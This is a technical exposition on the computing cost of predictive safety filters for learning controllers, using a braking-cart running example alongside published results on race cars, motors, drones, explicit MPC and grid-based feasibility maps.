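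The scheme relies on consecutive problems being similar enough that each iteration removes more error than the system's movement adds. This is less likely when the learning controller's proposals change abruptly. Even if the plans improve steadily, the current plan may not be a certificate, because it satisfies the linearised dynamics but not necessarily the real ones.

Suppose a robot must move 0.5 m sideways within the next metre of driving to clear a post. At a heading of θ radians, it moves sin θ metres sideways. The solver linearises around straight ahead, which replaces sin θ with θ, and chooses 0.5 rad. The robot would then move only 0.479 m sideways and clip the post by 2 cm. A second iteration, linearised around the new heading, would cut the shortfall to about 0.1 mm, but by then the robot has started on the first plan.

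Simulating the full dynamics before sending the action reveals the missing 2 cm, and the filter can then use its stored plan instead. If the dynamics are linear, the linearisation introduces no error. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues used real-time iteration in this way for the steering task in the table, with a linear vehicle model and a horizon of 80 steps. Their filter took 5.95 ms per step, well within the 50 ms period, though this is not a worst-case figure.

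### Bounds that hold for every query

Testing can miss the slowest queries, as it did for the 29-gram quadcopter, so guaranteeing that every answer meets its deadline requires a bound on query time that holds for all states.

An active-set solver that never returns to an earlier working set must eventually stop, but counting the possible working sets gives too large a bound on its iterations to be useful. The cart's 33 inequalities allow 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, working sets. A useful bound requires offline analysis. With a fixed linear model, only the measured state and the proposed action change between queries. An engineer can divide the full range of states and actions into regions within which the solver goes through the same sequence of working sets. The longest sequence gives the maximum number of iterations.

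This iteration bound holds only for the analysed model, limits, horizon and range of states. The analysis must also cover the solver's starting guess, which varies if the solver uses a warm start. To turn iterations into time, the engineer needs an upper limit on how long each iteration takes, which is hard to give if other programs share the processor. The number of regions can also grow very quickly with the size of the problem. For nonlinear systems, each linearisation produces a different QP, so a bound for one QP does not cover the whole query.

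### Two filters on hardware

The race car and the motor differ in almost every respect:

| | Miniature race car | Synchronous motor |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling period | 12.5 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Horizon | 60 steps | none at run time |
| Method | real-time iteration in acados | formulas computed offline |
| Processor | Intel i7-9750H | dSPACE 1007 |
| Mean time | not reported | 14.5 to 23.7 µs |
| Worst-case time | not reported | at most 28.04 µs |
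| Violations | car stayed on the track in the driver test | no count; currents stayed in the safe set |

The race car filter searches for a complete backup plan 80 times a second. If each planned step lasts one sampling period, the plan covers 0.75 s. The filter kept the physical car within its limits at this rate, but without solution times we can't tell how close it came to missing a deadline.

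The result also does not show that each action had a certificate, because the filter used real-time iteration and soft constraints. The soft constraints let the filter exceed the track limits and miss the terminal set, at a penalty, so that the solver always has something to return. Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) cite the race car as an example of this relaxation and note that it gives up the rigorous guarantee. The two-stage method of Wabersich and Zeilinger would restore a proven route back inside the limits, but it adds a second optimisation.

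On the motor, 1.4 ms, the slowest time measured for the 29-gram quadcopter, would be more than nine sampling periods. Earlier work applied a predictive safety filter to this type of motor and optimised over a horizon online. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues avoid the online search. The state consists of two currents and the action of two voltages, and at a constant 1,000 revolutions per minute a linear model describes how they interact. Offline, they computed the largest set of currents that the available voltages can keep within the limits. Each point in this set has a margin h, which is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. The filter chooses the voltages closest to the proposed ones that satisfy

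h(k+1) ≥ (1 − s)·h(k)

With s = 1, the rule only forbids leaving the set. With s = 0.2, at least 80 per cent of the margin must remain after each step, so the filter intervenes earlier and more gently. Even then, the margin can shrink to about 11 per cent of its initial value in ten steps (1.5 ms).

They solved this small QP in advance for all currents, proposed voltages and margins. The solution has 127 regions, each with a linear formula. At run time, the processor finds the right region and applies its formula, and the bound of 28.04 µs covers a search through all 127. That leaves almost 122 µs of each period for measuring the currents and setting the voltages. The worst case is less than twice the mean, a far smaller gap than in Lv and colleagues' quadrotor flights.

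The experiment is stronger evidence about timing than about safety. It shows the response to a sudden change in the proposed voltages at one motor speed. The currents never left the safe set, so the filter's recovery mechanism was not tested.

Reliable timing matters here because learning controllers already train on such motors. A Paderborn University paper on safe reinforcement learning in *IEEE Transactions on Power Electronics* describes a torque controller that learned on a real motor in under ten minutes. At one action every 150 µs, ten minutes contain four million actions, so a timing failure that affects one query in a million would occur about four times.

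### Certifying several actions at once

If one period is too short for a query, the oracle can certify a block of actions and prepare the next block while that one runs. For the cart, a block of five coasting steps gives the solver 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s. But at 2 m/s the cart covers a metre during the block and needs another metre to brake, so the block requires 2 m of track, compared with 1.2 m for a single coasting step followed by braking. The cart also runs for half a second without correcting the plan from new measurements, so the model's errors build up as they do over a five-step delay.

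*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) applies this idea to diffusion policies, which are neural networks that turn random noise into a short sequence of robot actions. The robot executes the first T actions of the sequence without replanning. The check predicts these T steps and H further steps of a backup that holds the position or brakes, and it requires a margin to every obstacle throughout. During the first T steps, it also limits how quickly the robot may use up that margin. This simulation with a distance test is closer to Bastani's shield than to a search for a plan.

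At each decision, the policy generates several sequences, eight in most of the experiments. The method discards those that fail the check and executes the one that a second network rates as most likely to complete the task. If none passes, it can follow the backup plan of the last certified block. The policy generates all the candidates in a single batched pass, and a decision took about 15 ms in a simulated task with a robot arm and a can. Moroncelli and Roveda tested the method on this task under five restrictions, such as a moving obstacle or a wall, with 200 episodes for each. The highest violation rate was 0.5 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a conventional filter and 73.5 per cent for the policy alone.

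The safety proof holds only if the prediction errors stay within the margins. If the prediction of the robot's movement is exact, the last backup remains safe indefinitely in front of a fixed obstacle. A moving obstacle could still reach the waiting robot after the H backup steps, because the check covers only those steps.

A certified block can also lead to a dead end, where the backup is safe but the policy no longer generates any sequence that passes. Moroncelli and Roveda therefore also estimate how likely each candidate is to leave certified sequences available at later decisions. In a simulated driving task where a forbidden zone blocks one of two routes, this raised the success rate from 81 to 99 per cent. The estimate requires simulating many possible continuations or training another network on earlier runs, and the simulations use some of the time gained by the longer block.

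## Querying the oracle during training

A learning controller in operation needs one answer from the oracle per sampling period. During training by trial and error, it may need millions. A simulation can be paused until each answer arrives, so total computing time matters more there than the deadline.

### Counting the queries

With one 10 ms query per step, a million training steps add just under three hours of solving. A billion steps add about 116 days if the solver answers one query at a time. Running a thousand simulations in parallel would bring this back to about three hours, if the hardware can solve a thousand queries in the same 10 ms. Repeating the training multiplies the total by the number of runs.

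The total depends mainly on what the designer uses the oracle for:

| Use of the oracle | Queries during training | Queries in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter every training step | at least one per step | one per sampling period |
| Filter only after training | none | one per sampling period |
| Label chosen state-action pairs | one per label | none, unless a filter stays in place |

Labelling 100,000 pairs at 10 ms each takes 17 minutes, however long the training lasts. On a real machine, however, querying during training adds no time, because a 10 ms query fits into each 0.1 s period. A million steps of the cart take 28 hours with or without the queries.

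### What the learner gets instead

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort methods by how they change the learner's action. Take the cart at 1.15 m and 2 m/s, where the filter with N = 11 certifies the actions from −2 to −0.5, and suppose the learner proposes 1:

| Method | Action executed |
|---|---|
| Replacement by the backup action | −2 |
| Replacement by a random certified action | between −2 and −0.5, on average −1.25 |
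| Projection to the nearest certified action | −0.5 |
| Resampling from the policy | the first new proposal that passes |
| Masking | the learner can only choose between −2 and −0.5 |

Backup replacement and projection take one query each. Resampling takes one per draw, and the number of draws depends on the policy. If the policy proposes every acceleration with equal probability, 37.5 per cent of its proposals pass and it needs 2.7 draws on average. If its proposals follow a normal distribution around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one in 740 passes. Random replacement and masking need the whole set of certified actions. For the cart, this set is an interval, and two optimisations find its ends, but the set is much harder to compute when there are many action variables. Krasowski and colleagues note that replacement by a failsafe controller is the only feasible option when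 there is no time to build the set.

They also ran the first benchmark of replacement, projection and masking together, on balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor. All the methods kept the systems safe. Averaged over five learning algorithms, replacement performed best, although projection changes the action less. The tasks may partly explain this, because in both the learner has to hold a system at rest, and moving away from the limits usually helps with that too. A cart that has to park close to the wall would lose more time to needless full braking.

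### Many proposals, one executed action

With projection, the cart executes −0.5 whether the learner proposes −0.4, 1 or 2, so all three proposals lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. In the cart's present state, it affects 62.5 per cent of the action range.

Many algorithms train a second network beside the policy, the critic, which estimates the total future reward q after an action u in a given state. For a policy without randomness, the training algorithm changes each policy parameter θ in the direction that raises the expected total reward J:

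dJ/dθ = average of (dq/du) · (du/dθ)

Suppose the policy proposes 1, and the critic has correctly learned that all proposals above −0.5 have the same value. Then dq/du is zero and this state contributes nothing to the update. This is harmless if −0.5 is the best certified action, but if −1 would be better, the learner can discover that only when random exploration takes a proposal below −0.5.

The designer can also make the projection the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. The critic then judges the executed action p:

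dJ/dθ = average of (dq/dp) · (dp/du) · (du/dθ)

For the cart, dp/du is 1 for proposals below −0.5 but 0 above it, where the signal vanishes again. With several action variables, only the part of the signal perpendicular to the limit is lost. Markgraf and colleagues point out that a learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors may leave some slope for the policy to follow, whereas the zero in the projection's derivative is exact.

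They also prove that the two designs produce identical updates from identical starting values when the policy is stochastic and the critic evaluates only states.

### The nearest safe action may not be the best one

Aliasing slows learning, but projection can also spoil a result that the learner has already got right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows this for Q-learning, which has no separate policy network and picks the action with the best estimated value.

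Consider a robot that chooses an acceleration x and a turning rate y, and suppose it has learned that the future cost of an action is

(x − 1)² + (x − 1)·y + y²

The cost is lowest, at zero, for x = 1 and y = 0. Now suppose the oracle certifies only actions with x ≤ 0. Projection gives x = 0 and y = 0, which costs 1. But x = 0 and y = 0.5 is also certified and costs only 0.75. If the robot may not accelerate, it should turn, and the projection misses this because it measures distance between actions and ignores cost. (The cart has only one action variable, so with a cost that has a single valley, the nearest certified action is also the best.)

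Gros and colleagues propose minimising the learned cost directly over the certified actions. The learning update must apply the same restriction when estimating the next action's cost. This removes the loss but makes the query harder, because a cost learned by a neural network, unlike a squared distance, usually isn't convex.

For policies trained by gradients, they derive the factor that accounts for the projection. With linear limits, this factor is the matrix N·Nᵀ, where the columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors along which the action can move without leaving the active limits. For the robot, this matrix keeps the gradient for turning and removes the one for acceleration. The corrected gradient is unbiased, because a slightly different acceleration proposal would change nothing, but it gives the learner no reason to stop proposing x = 1.

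### Recording and penalising corrections

After a correction, the training algorithm has to store either the proposed or the executed action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that which one to store depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions chosen by the current policy, so they must store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions from any source, so they may store the executed action instead, as if the filter were an expert giving a demonstration. The critic then learns the value of −0.5 correctly, but its estimates for the proposals that the filter changed are guesses because it has no data on them.

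The most common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = α · (u − p)²

With α = 1, the cart's learner loses 0.25 for proposing 0 and 2.25 for proposing 1, so its reward now improves as the proposal approaches −0.5. Unlike a penalty for violations, this penalty applies before any limit is broken. A constant penalty per intervention would signal that the learner had crossed the boundary, but it would be the same for both proposals and so provide no gradient beyond the boundary.

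If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't fix the zero derivative. Designers usually add the squared correction to the policy's training objective instead. This term moves the proposed action only as far as the edge of the certified set, and it covers only the current step. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train another critic to estimate the sum of all future corrections, and use its gradient with respect to the proposed action.

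They compared the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, steadying a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and heating a building cheaply. They trained each configuration seven times. With a random policy and a critic for states, the two designs achieved the same return, as expected from the proof. With a deterministic policy and no remedy, leaving the filter in the environment was clearly better on three tasks and about equal on the pendulum. Several runs with the projection inside the policy never converged.

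The remedies reversed this ranking. On every task, at least one of the repaired versions with the projection inside the policy matched or beat the environment version with penalties. But differentiating through the projection made training take 3 to 12 times as long. The comparison also uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a designer who has to guess the weight should expect somewhat worse results. On the obstacle task, each of the remedies made the random policy perform slightly worse.

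### A drone that trains with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering during training. Their simulated quadrotor has 12 state variables and must fly a figure of eight in five seconds, at 50 actions per second. The maximum reward is 1 per step, so a perfect flight would have a total reward of 250. The position limits are 5 per cent tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would violate them.

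The standard learner trained without a filter, in some versions with a penalty β for each violation. The other learner trained with three changes: the filter corrected every action, the reward included the correction penalty, and each episode started from a state in which the filter could find a plan. The third change costs further queries, because the program draws random starting states until one passes. Every variant had five training runs and flew from 100 starting states. These are averages from *Safety Filtering While Training*:

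| | Standard, β = 0 | Standard, β = 0.1 | Filtered, α = 1 | Filtered, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with the filter | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Return without the filter | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 |
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Time per training step (ms) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining 0.22 per cent of violations come from softened limits. With the filter on, no controller broke a limit in the final tests.

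Filtering added about 9 ms to each step, close to the 10 ms assumed above. With all three changes, training steps took five times as long, but learners with filtered actions and safe starts passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps as the standard learner. They would therefore have needed about twice as much computing time. On a real drone, each step takes 20 ms of flight regardless of the solver, so fewer steps would take less time.

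With α = 1, switching the filter off cut the return from 214 to 31, which shows how far the learner had come to rely on the filter. A heavier penalty kept the return up, but every controller broke limits without the filter, so a designer who trains with a filter has to leave it on afterwards.

They also trained controllers in a more detailed simulator and flew them on a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0. Over five flights each, the filtered learner with α = 1 returned 316 out of 375, against 312 for a standard learner with β = 1 and 264 for one without a penalty. The detailed simulator was already slow, so filtering lengthened a training step only from about 14 to 16 ms. The filter's error bound in these flights was the mean error plus three standard deviations. This was less than half the largest error they had measured, so the filter's guarantee was not strict.

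### Training first and filtering later

If training happens in a simulator, a crash does no damage, so a designer can leave the filter out until the controller is finished and avoid all queries during training. The drone results partly support this approach. A standard learner with a well-chosen violation penalty came within 2 per cent of the filtered one, both in simulation and on the real drone, and the difference is smaller than the spread between runs in simulation. The standard learner's training steps took a quarter of the time.

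Leaving out the penalty as well is a poor choice. The filtered learner then did 7 per cent better than the standard learner in simulation and 20 per cent better on the drone, because the standard learner had trained without corrections. The penalty also needs tuning, since training did not converge with β above 1.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering from the start of training does not reduce the performance the learner eventually reaches, provided that the filter is permissive enough. That condition matters for predictive filters. With a horizon of N = 9, the filter keeps the cart from exceeding 1.6 m/s, so a learner trained under it gains no experience of higher speeds. If the designer later extends the horizon, the learner has to train again to benefit.

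Training on a real machine must include the filter from the start. In a simulator, the choice between filtering during training and filtering later depends on how long a query takes relative to a simulated step. Filtering made training steps five times slower in the fast simulator and about 14 per cent slower in the detailed one.

### Asking only where the answer is open

Filtering queries the oracle at every step, even when the answer is obvious from earlier ones. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that avoids these unnecessary queries. Its oracle answers yes or no, only between episodes, and only about states that the learner has already visited. The intended oracle is a human expert, but a predictive oracle can give the same kind of answer.

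SABRE starts with a class of candidate safety rules, one of which must be the true one. For the cart, the class could be "an action is safe if d ≥ c·v² after it", with c unknown. The true value is 0.25. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed c to between 0.20 and 0.28, and the cart is at 1.15 m and 2 m/s with five possible actions:

| Action | d/v² afterwards | What the remaining rules imply |
|---|---|---|
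| −2 | 0.296 | safe |
| −1 | 0.265 | open |
| 0 | 0.238 | open |
| 1 | 0.214 | open |
| 2 | 0.194 | unsafe |

Only three of the five actions need a query. The oracle certifies −1 and rejects 0 and 1. These answers narrow c to between 0.238 and 0.265, a third of the previous range, without the cart having to carry out any of the three actions.

The full algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Keep every candidate rule that agrees with all the answers so far.
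2. Allow only policies that are safe under all of these rules. A policy known to be safe in advance, such as standing still, always qualifies.
3. Train a policy with a temporary reward for visiting states in which the safety of some action is still open.
4. Run this policy for a batch of episodes, then query the oracle about the open actions in the states it visited.

At the end, SABRE trains on the real reward, using only policies that are safe under every remaining rule. Step 4 saves queries, and step 3 ensures that the open region shrinks. A learner that pursued its task and asked whenever it was unsure might rarely return to the open region, and nothing would limit its total number of queries.

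Under these assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With high probability, it also finds a policy within ε of the best safe one, if the learning algorithm it uses can optimise any reward it receives and two measures of the problem's complexity are finite. Leaving out smaller terms, for episodes of H steps the number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, while the number of queries grows as H²·log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes at least ten times as many episodes but only about twice as many queries.

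Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial problem with five steps per episode and four actions. Over 7,000 episodes, it queried roughly 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered, took no unsafe actions and ended with a nearly optimal policy. They designed the problem so that a low-reward detour is the fastest way to learn the safety rule, which suits an algorithm that first explores to learn what is safe.

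The SABRE paper acknowledges that its assumption about the candidate rules is the weak point, and a predictive oracle can easily violate it. With N = 9, the cart's oracle refuses every action at 2 m/s even a kilometre from the wall, but accepts slow movement close to the wall. No value of c fits both answers. A solver that fails to find an existing plan causes the same problem, because SABRE treats each refusal as correct and discards every rule that contradicts it.

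Checking whether an answer is still open also takes computation. In the experiment, which used linear rules, each check required solving linear programs. That is little effort compared with asking a person. But the cart's yes/no query is also a small linear program, so SABRE would save little computation there. It could save more on a nonlinear system like the parking car, whose filter takes 80 ms per query.

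## Feasibility maps computed by sets and by grids

SABRE skips queries whose answers follow from earlier ones. A designer can also compute all the answers before the controller starts, because only the state and the proposed action change between queries.

### Three things to store

A feasibility map is the set of all pairs (x, u) for which the planning problem has a solution when x is the measured state and u is the first action. It is easy to confuse with two other stored objects. For the cart at 1.15 m and 2 m/s, with N = 11, they compare as follows:

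| Stored object | Input | Output | For the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility map | state and proposed action | yes or no | yes for −0.6, no for 0 |
| Map of safe states | state | yes or no | yes |
| Stored control law | state | one action | the stored controller's own choice |

A state can be safe even when coasting from it is not, so a map of safe states alone isn't enough to determine whether a proposed action is safe. A stored control law gives one good action but doesn't show whether any other action is safe.

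A map of safe states becomes an action test once the designer adds the model. Let C(j) be the set of states from which some plan of j steps stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set. Then a permitted action u in a permitted state x passes the query with horizon N exactly when

f(x, u) is in C(N−1)

Testing an action requires computing only the next state and looking it up. From 1.15 m and 2 m/s, the action −0.6 leads to 0.953 m and 1.94 m/s, which is in C(10). Coasting leads to 0.95 m and 2 m/s, which is outside C(10).

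### Working backwards from the terminal set

For a linear model with linear limits, a designer can exactly compute these sets, known as controllable sets. C(0) is the terminal set, and C(j+1) contains every permitted state from which some permitted action leads into C(j).

For the cart, C(0) consists of the states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. To stop in one step, the cart needs a = −10v. The motor can deliver this only for speeds between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s (a negative speed means rolling away from the wall), and the cart covers 0.05·v metres while stopping. C(1) is therefore

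−0.2 ≤ v ≤ 0.2, d ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0.05v

The highest speed in C(j) is 0.2·j m/s. From that speed the cart needs 0.01·j² metres to stop, which is 1 cm for j = 1 and 1 m for j = 10.

C(10) takes 13 inequalities. Two of them bound the speed, one is d ≥ 0, and the other ten are straight lines that together approximate the braking curve d = v²/4. Near 2 m/s, the line that matters is

d ≥ 0.95v − 0.9

The action −0.5 leads to 0.9525 m and 1.95 m/s, which lies exactly on this line, so −0.5 is the largest action that passes. With the stored set, the query takes two update formulas and 13 comparisons instead of a linear program with 33 unknowns.

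Every state in C(j) is also in C(j+1), because the cart can always spend the extra step at rest. If the designer stops the computation early, the result is a smaller set that is still safe, so its only errors are false rejections.

Eliminating the action takes the most computation in each step. It turns conditions on the state and action together into conditions on the state alone. For the cart this is easy, since full braking always leaves the most room. In general, a classical method pairs every inequality that bounds the action from above with every inequality that bounds it from below. With 15 of each, one elimination produces 225 inequalities. Many are redundant, and the software has to find and remove them before it eliminates the next action variable or goes back another step.

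### Explicit MPC

Explicit MPC stores the control law, so applying it takes no optimisation at run time. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues set out the method for linear systems in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002). The method uses the active-set solver's working sets, which are the limits that the plan meets exactly.

For a fixed working set, the best plan solves a system of linear equations, so its first action is a linear formula in the measured state. The formula holds if the plan breaks no other limit and no multiplier is negative. Both conditions are linear inequalities, so the states that meet them form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. Offline, a program finds all the working sets that occur and stores each region's inequalities and formula. At run time, the controller finds the region that contains the current state and evaluates that region's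 formula.

For a safety filter, the proposed action is one more input to the stored law. These are the regions for the cart with N = 11, restricted to a speed of exactly 2 m/s and to proposals between −2 and 2:

| Distance d (m) | Proposal u (m/s²) | Action returned |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.0 | any | none |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | up to 10d − 12 | u |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | above 10d − 12 | 10d − 12 |
| above 1.2 | up to 0 | u |
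| above 1.2 | above 0 | 0 |

At 1.15 m, the formula gives −0.5, as before. If the speed varies too, the third row's formula becomes 10d − 10.5v + 9. The last row is a false rejection caused by the horizon, which leaves ten steps for braking and so limits the cart to 2 m/s.

This stored filter contains the feasibility map as well. If it returns the proposal unchanged, the answer is yes, and otherwise it is no.

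The number of regions determines the memory and lookup time. Almost none of the cart's 8.6 billion possible working sets occur, and about a dozen regions are enough to describe the filter's action. For larger problems, each added limit or planned step can split existing regions, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially.

For the electric motor's filter, searching all 127 regions takes at most 28.04 µs, or about 0.22 µs per region. At that rate, searching about 680 regions would fill the sampling period and leave no time to measure the currents. Memory is a smaller problem. With five inputs, the formulas for two voltages take 12 numbers per region. If each region has ten faces, the inequalities for those faces take another 60 numbers, and the whole law takes about 37 kB at four bytes per number.

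A search tree can speed up the lookup by ruling out about half of the remaining regions with each comparison. For 127 regions, a balanced tree would need about seven comparisons. However, the program also has to store the tree, and regions that straddle a dividing line appear in more than one branch.

### A stored set and a small online program

The motor needs so few regions partly because its filter plans only one step ahead and uses a precomputed set of safe currents in place of the rest of the horizon. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues use the same design for systems too large for a stored control law, keeping the set but solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

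They obtain the margin h by scaling. To find the margin of a state, the program shrinks the whole set towards its centre until the state lies exactly on the edge. If the scaling factor is γ, the margin is

h = 1 − γ

Suppose the cart runs on a track two metres long with a wall at each end, and the centre of its safe set is the resting state in the middle. When the cart is 1.15 m from one wall and approaching it at 2 m/s, its state lies on the edge of a copy of the set shrunk toward that centre to about 0.93 of its size, so its margin is about 0.07. The filter accepts actions up to −0.48 if one step may use up the whole margin (s = 1 in the motor's rule), but only up to about −1.58 if a step may use up at most a fifth of it (s = 0.2).

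The unknowns in the optimisation problem are the action and the next scaling factor. If the set consists of linear inequalities of the form "something ≤ 1", the filter replaces the 1 with the next scaling factor and applies the inequalities to the next state. If the set comes from an ordinary MPC problem instead, the filter scales all the limits of that problem together. This avoids computing the set in advance, but requires the long plan again and most of its computing time.

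The difficulty then lies in the offline computation. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues tested it on a simulated chain of five inverted pendulums with ten state variables and five actions. A classical method for computing the largest safe set had not finished when they stopped it after 24 hours. They obtained an inner approximation in about a second by using a zonotope, which is the set of all points

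c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λ₅₀g₅₀

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and every λ may take any value between −1 and 1. Storing c and 50 vectors in ten dimensions takes 510 numbers. A list of inequalities for the same shape could have about five billion entries, one for each flat face.

In exchange, checking whether a state lies in the zonotope requires searching for suitable values of λ. The online problem had 55 unknowns (five actions and 50 λ's) and took 3.4 ms on average to solve (standard deviation 1.7 ms), with a sampling period of 100 ms. Comparing a second for the zonotope with more than a day for the classical method is slightly unfair, because the zonotope accounted for disturbances, while the classical method was computing the exact largest set without them. The classical method never finished, so it is unclear how much of the safe region the zonotope misses.

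The set can also be the basis of a recovery guarantee. For the chain, they computed a zonotope that remains safe under artificial disturbances of up to 1 in every state variable, with each variable limited to the range −10 to 10. They then treated a copy scaled to 90 per cent as the safe set. If the state is outside the copy but inside the original, the filter steers it back. In their simulations, the chain started outside the smaller set and received random proposals, and it returned every time. The guarantee makes the filter more restrictive, because scaling a ten-dimensional set to 90 per cent leaves only 35 per cent of its volume.

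### The cart on a grid

All these sets rely on linear dynamics, whereas a grid works for any model the oracle can handle. The designer picks a finite number of states and actions, queries the oracle once for each combination and stores the answers.

A grid for the cart could cover distances from 0 to 2 m and speeds from 0 to 2 m/s, both in steps of 0.02, and actions from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. This gives 101 × 101 × 41 = 418,241 entries. Storing one bit per entry takes about 52 kB, and computing them all at 1 ms per query takes about seven minutes.

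Most of these entries are unnecessary, because if an action is certified, braking harder is certified too. The designer can instead store just the largest certified action for each state, which takes 10,201 entries, or about 10 kB at one byte each. Finding that action among 41 by binary search takes at most six queries per state, so the whole map takes about a minute to compute. A map that records only whether each state is safe needs 10,201 bits, or about 1.3 kB, and takes ten seconds to compute.

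### Rounding to the safe side

The real cart is almost never exactly on a grid point. At 2 m/s, the stored action is −0.6 for 1.14 m and −0.4 for 1.16 m. A cart at 1.15 m falls between the two entries, and the rounding rule decides whether it crashes:

| Rule | Action returned | Outcome if the cart then brakes fully |
|---|---|---|
| Round up to 1.16 m | −0.4 | hits the wall at 0.18 m/s |
| Round down to 1.14 m | −0.6 | stops 1.2 cm short |

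Rounding up produces a false acceptance, even though every stored entry is correct. It is safe to round every quantity in the direction that makes the situation worse. For the cart, this means rounding distance down, speed up and, if the proposed action falls between two grid actions, acceleration up. The true state is then at least as safe as the one in the table. The rounded map is an inner approximation, so its only errors are false rejections.

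According to the formula 10d − 10.5v + 9, rounding the distance down by almost 0.02 m lowers the largest certified action by almost 0.2 m/s², and rounding the speed up by almost 0.02 m/s lowers it by about another 0.2 m/s². Halving the grid spacing halves this loss but quadruples the number of states.

Interpolation loses less. The average of −0.6 and −0.4 is −0.5, the exact answer at 1.15 m. Averaging is safe for the cart because its planning problem is convex, so the average of two permitted plans is a permitted plan for the average state. If all the grid points around a state have certified actions, a weighted average of those actions is certified too. For a nonlinear system, the average may be unsafe.

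Many systems also have no direction that is always worse. A pendulum moving right is in more danger if it is already right of upright, and in less danger if it is left of upright. For such systems, the designer can use the nearest grid point and subtract a margin for the most the certified actions can change within half a grid step. For the cart, this margin is 0.01 × 10 + 0.01 × 10.5, or about 0.2 m/s², which lowers the −0.4 at 1.16 m to roughly −0.6. The method works for nonlinear systems if the designer knows a bound on how fast the certified actions can change with the state. Near sharp edges of the safe region, that bound may be very large.

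The smaller map of safe states saves memory by dropping the action axis, but its rounding makes the filter stricter. To test −0.6 from 1.15 m, the program computes the next state, 0.953 m and 1.94 m/s, and rounds the distance down to 0.94 m. C(10) requires 0.943 m at that speed, so the program rejects −0.6. The largest action that passes is −0.8.

### A certified step into a blank entry

Rounding can also break recursive feasibility. Suppose the cart is at 1.02 m and 2 m/s, which is a grid point. The stored action of −1.8 is correct and leads to 0.829 m and 1.82 m/s, from which the cart can stop with a millimetre to spare. But the program rounds 0.829 m down to 0.82 m. The cart could not stop from there, so the program finds no certified action.

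The cart is still safe if it brakes fully. An online filter would have a backup plan for this case, but a map of yes/no answers does not contain one. The designer can store a backup action for every state or use a backup policy that needs no storage, such as full braking.

Another remedy is to remove such entries in advance. A program deletes every state-action pair whose next state, after rounding, has no certified action left. Deleting a pair can leave another state with no certified action, so the program repeats the pass until nothing changes. Every remaining action then leads to a state with at least one remaining action, so the controller can use the map indefinitely without a backup plan.

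*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) applies this condition to a simulated aircraft. The method divides the state space into a finite number of abstract states. An action is admissible if it respects the hard limits for one step and leads to an abstract state in the feasible set. The learner uses tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values, and chooses only among admissible actions. This is the masking method from the previous section, using a stored map and a model to find the certified actions.

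When the learner picks an action, it considers only admissible actions close to the previous one on the action grid. Its value estimates still use all admissible actions, so the previous action does not distort them. As with the cart's grid, such a mask protects a real aircraft only if the answer for each abstract state holds for every physical state it represents.

### Ten points on thirteen axes

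The quadrotor model that Wabersich and Zeilinger used has ten state variables and three actions. A feasibility map on a grid over all thirteen, with only ten points per axis, has 10¹³ entries. Storing them takes 1.25 TB at one bit each, and computing them takes more than 300 years at 1 ms per query.

Dropping the action axes makes the map much smaller. A map of safe states has 10¹⁰ entries, which take 1.25 GB to store and 116 days to compute. Computing a thousand queries at once would reduce the time to about three hours.

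But ten points per axis is too coarse. For the cart, the points would be 22 cm apart, and rounding the distance alone could lower the largest certified action by 2.2 m/s², more than half of the motor's range. At the cart's resolution of 101 points per axis, the quadrotor's map of safe states would have about 10²⁰ entries and take up 14 million terabytes. Faster processors would not help, because each added state variable multiplies the number of entries by 101.

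Designers can use fewer grid points by making the grid finer near the edge of the safe region and coarser elsewhere. But the edge has only one dimension fewer than the state space, so with ten state variables the fine grid must still cover a nine-dimensional surface.

### An offline oracle for a laboratory device

Grids are much more practical for small machines. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) used a precomputed feasibility map while a learning controller trained on a physical device. They wanted to avoid solving planning problems online, which is often too slow for fast control loops.

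They run MPC offline, with a mathematical model of the device, and use it as an oracle to define what they call a feasible state-action space. They also count a state as unsafe if a violation has become inevitable, as it is past the cart's point of no return. During training and afterwards, a deterministic filter projects each unsafe action the learner proposes onto the feasible set, so the learner can explore freely within that set without waiting for a solver.

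The testbed is nonlinear and has one degree of freedom, such as turning about a single axis. Schäfer and colleagues report that the policy explored successfully and converged stably on the hardware. If an angle, a speed and one motor command describe the device, its map has three axes, like the cart's. The experiment supports using feasibility maps on real hardware, but it does not test maps with more dimensions.

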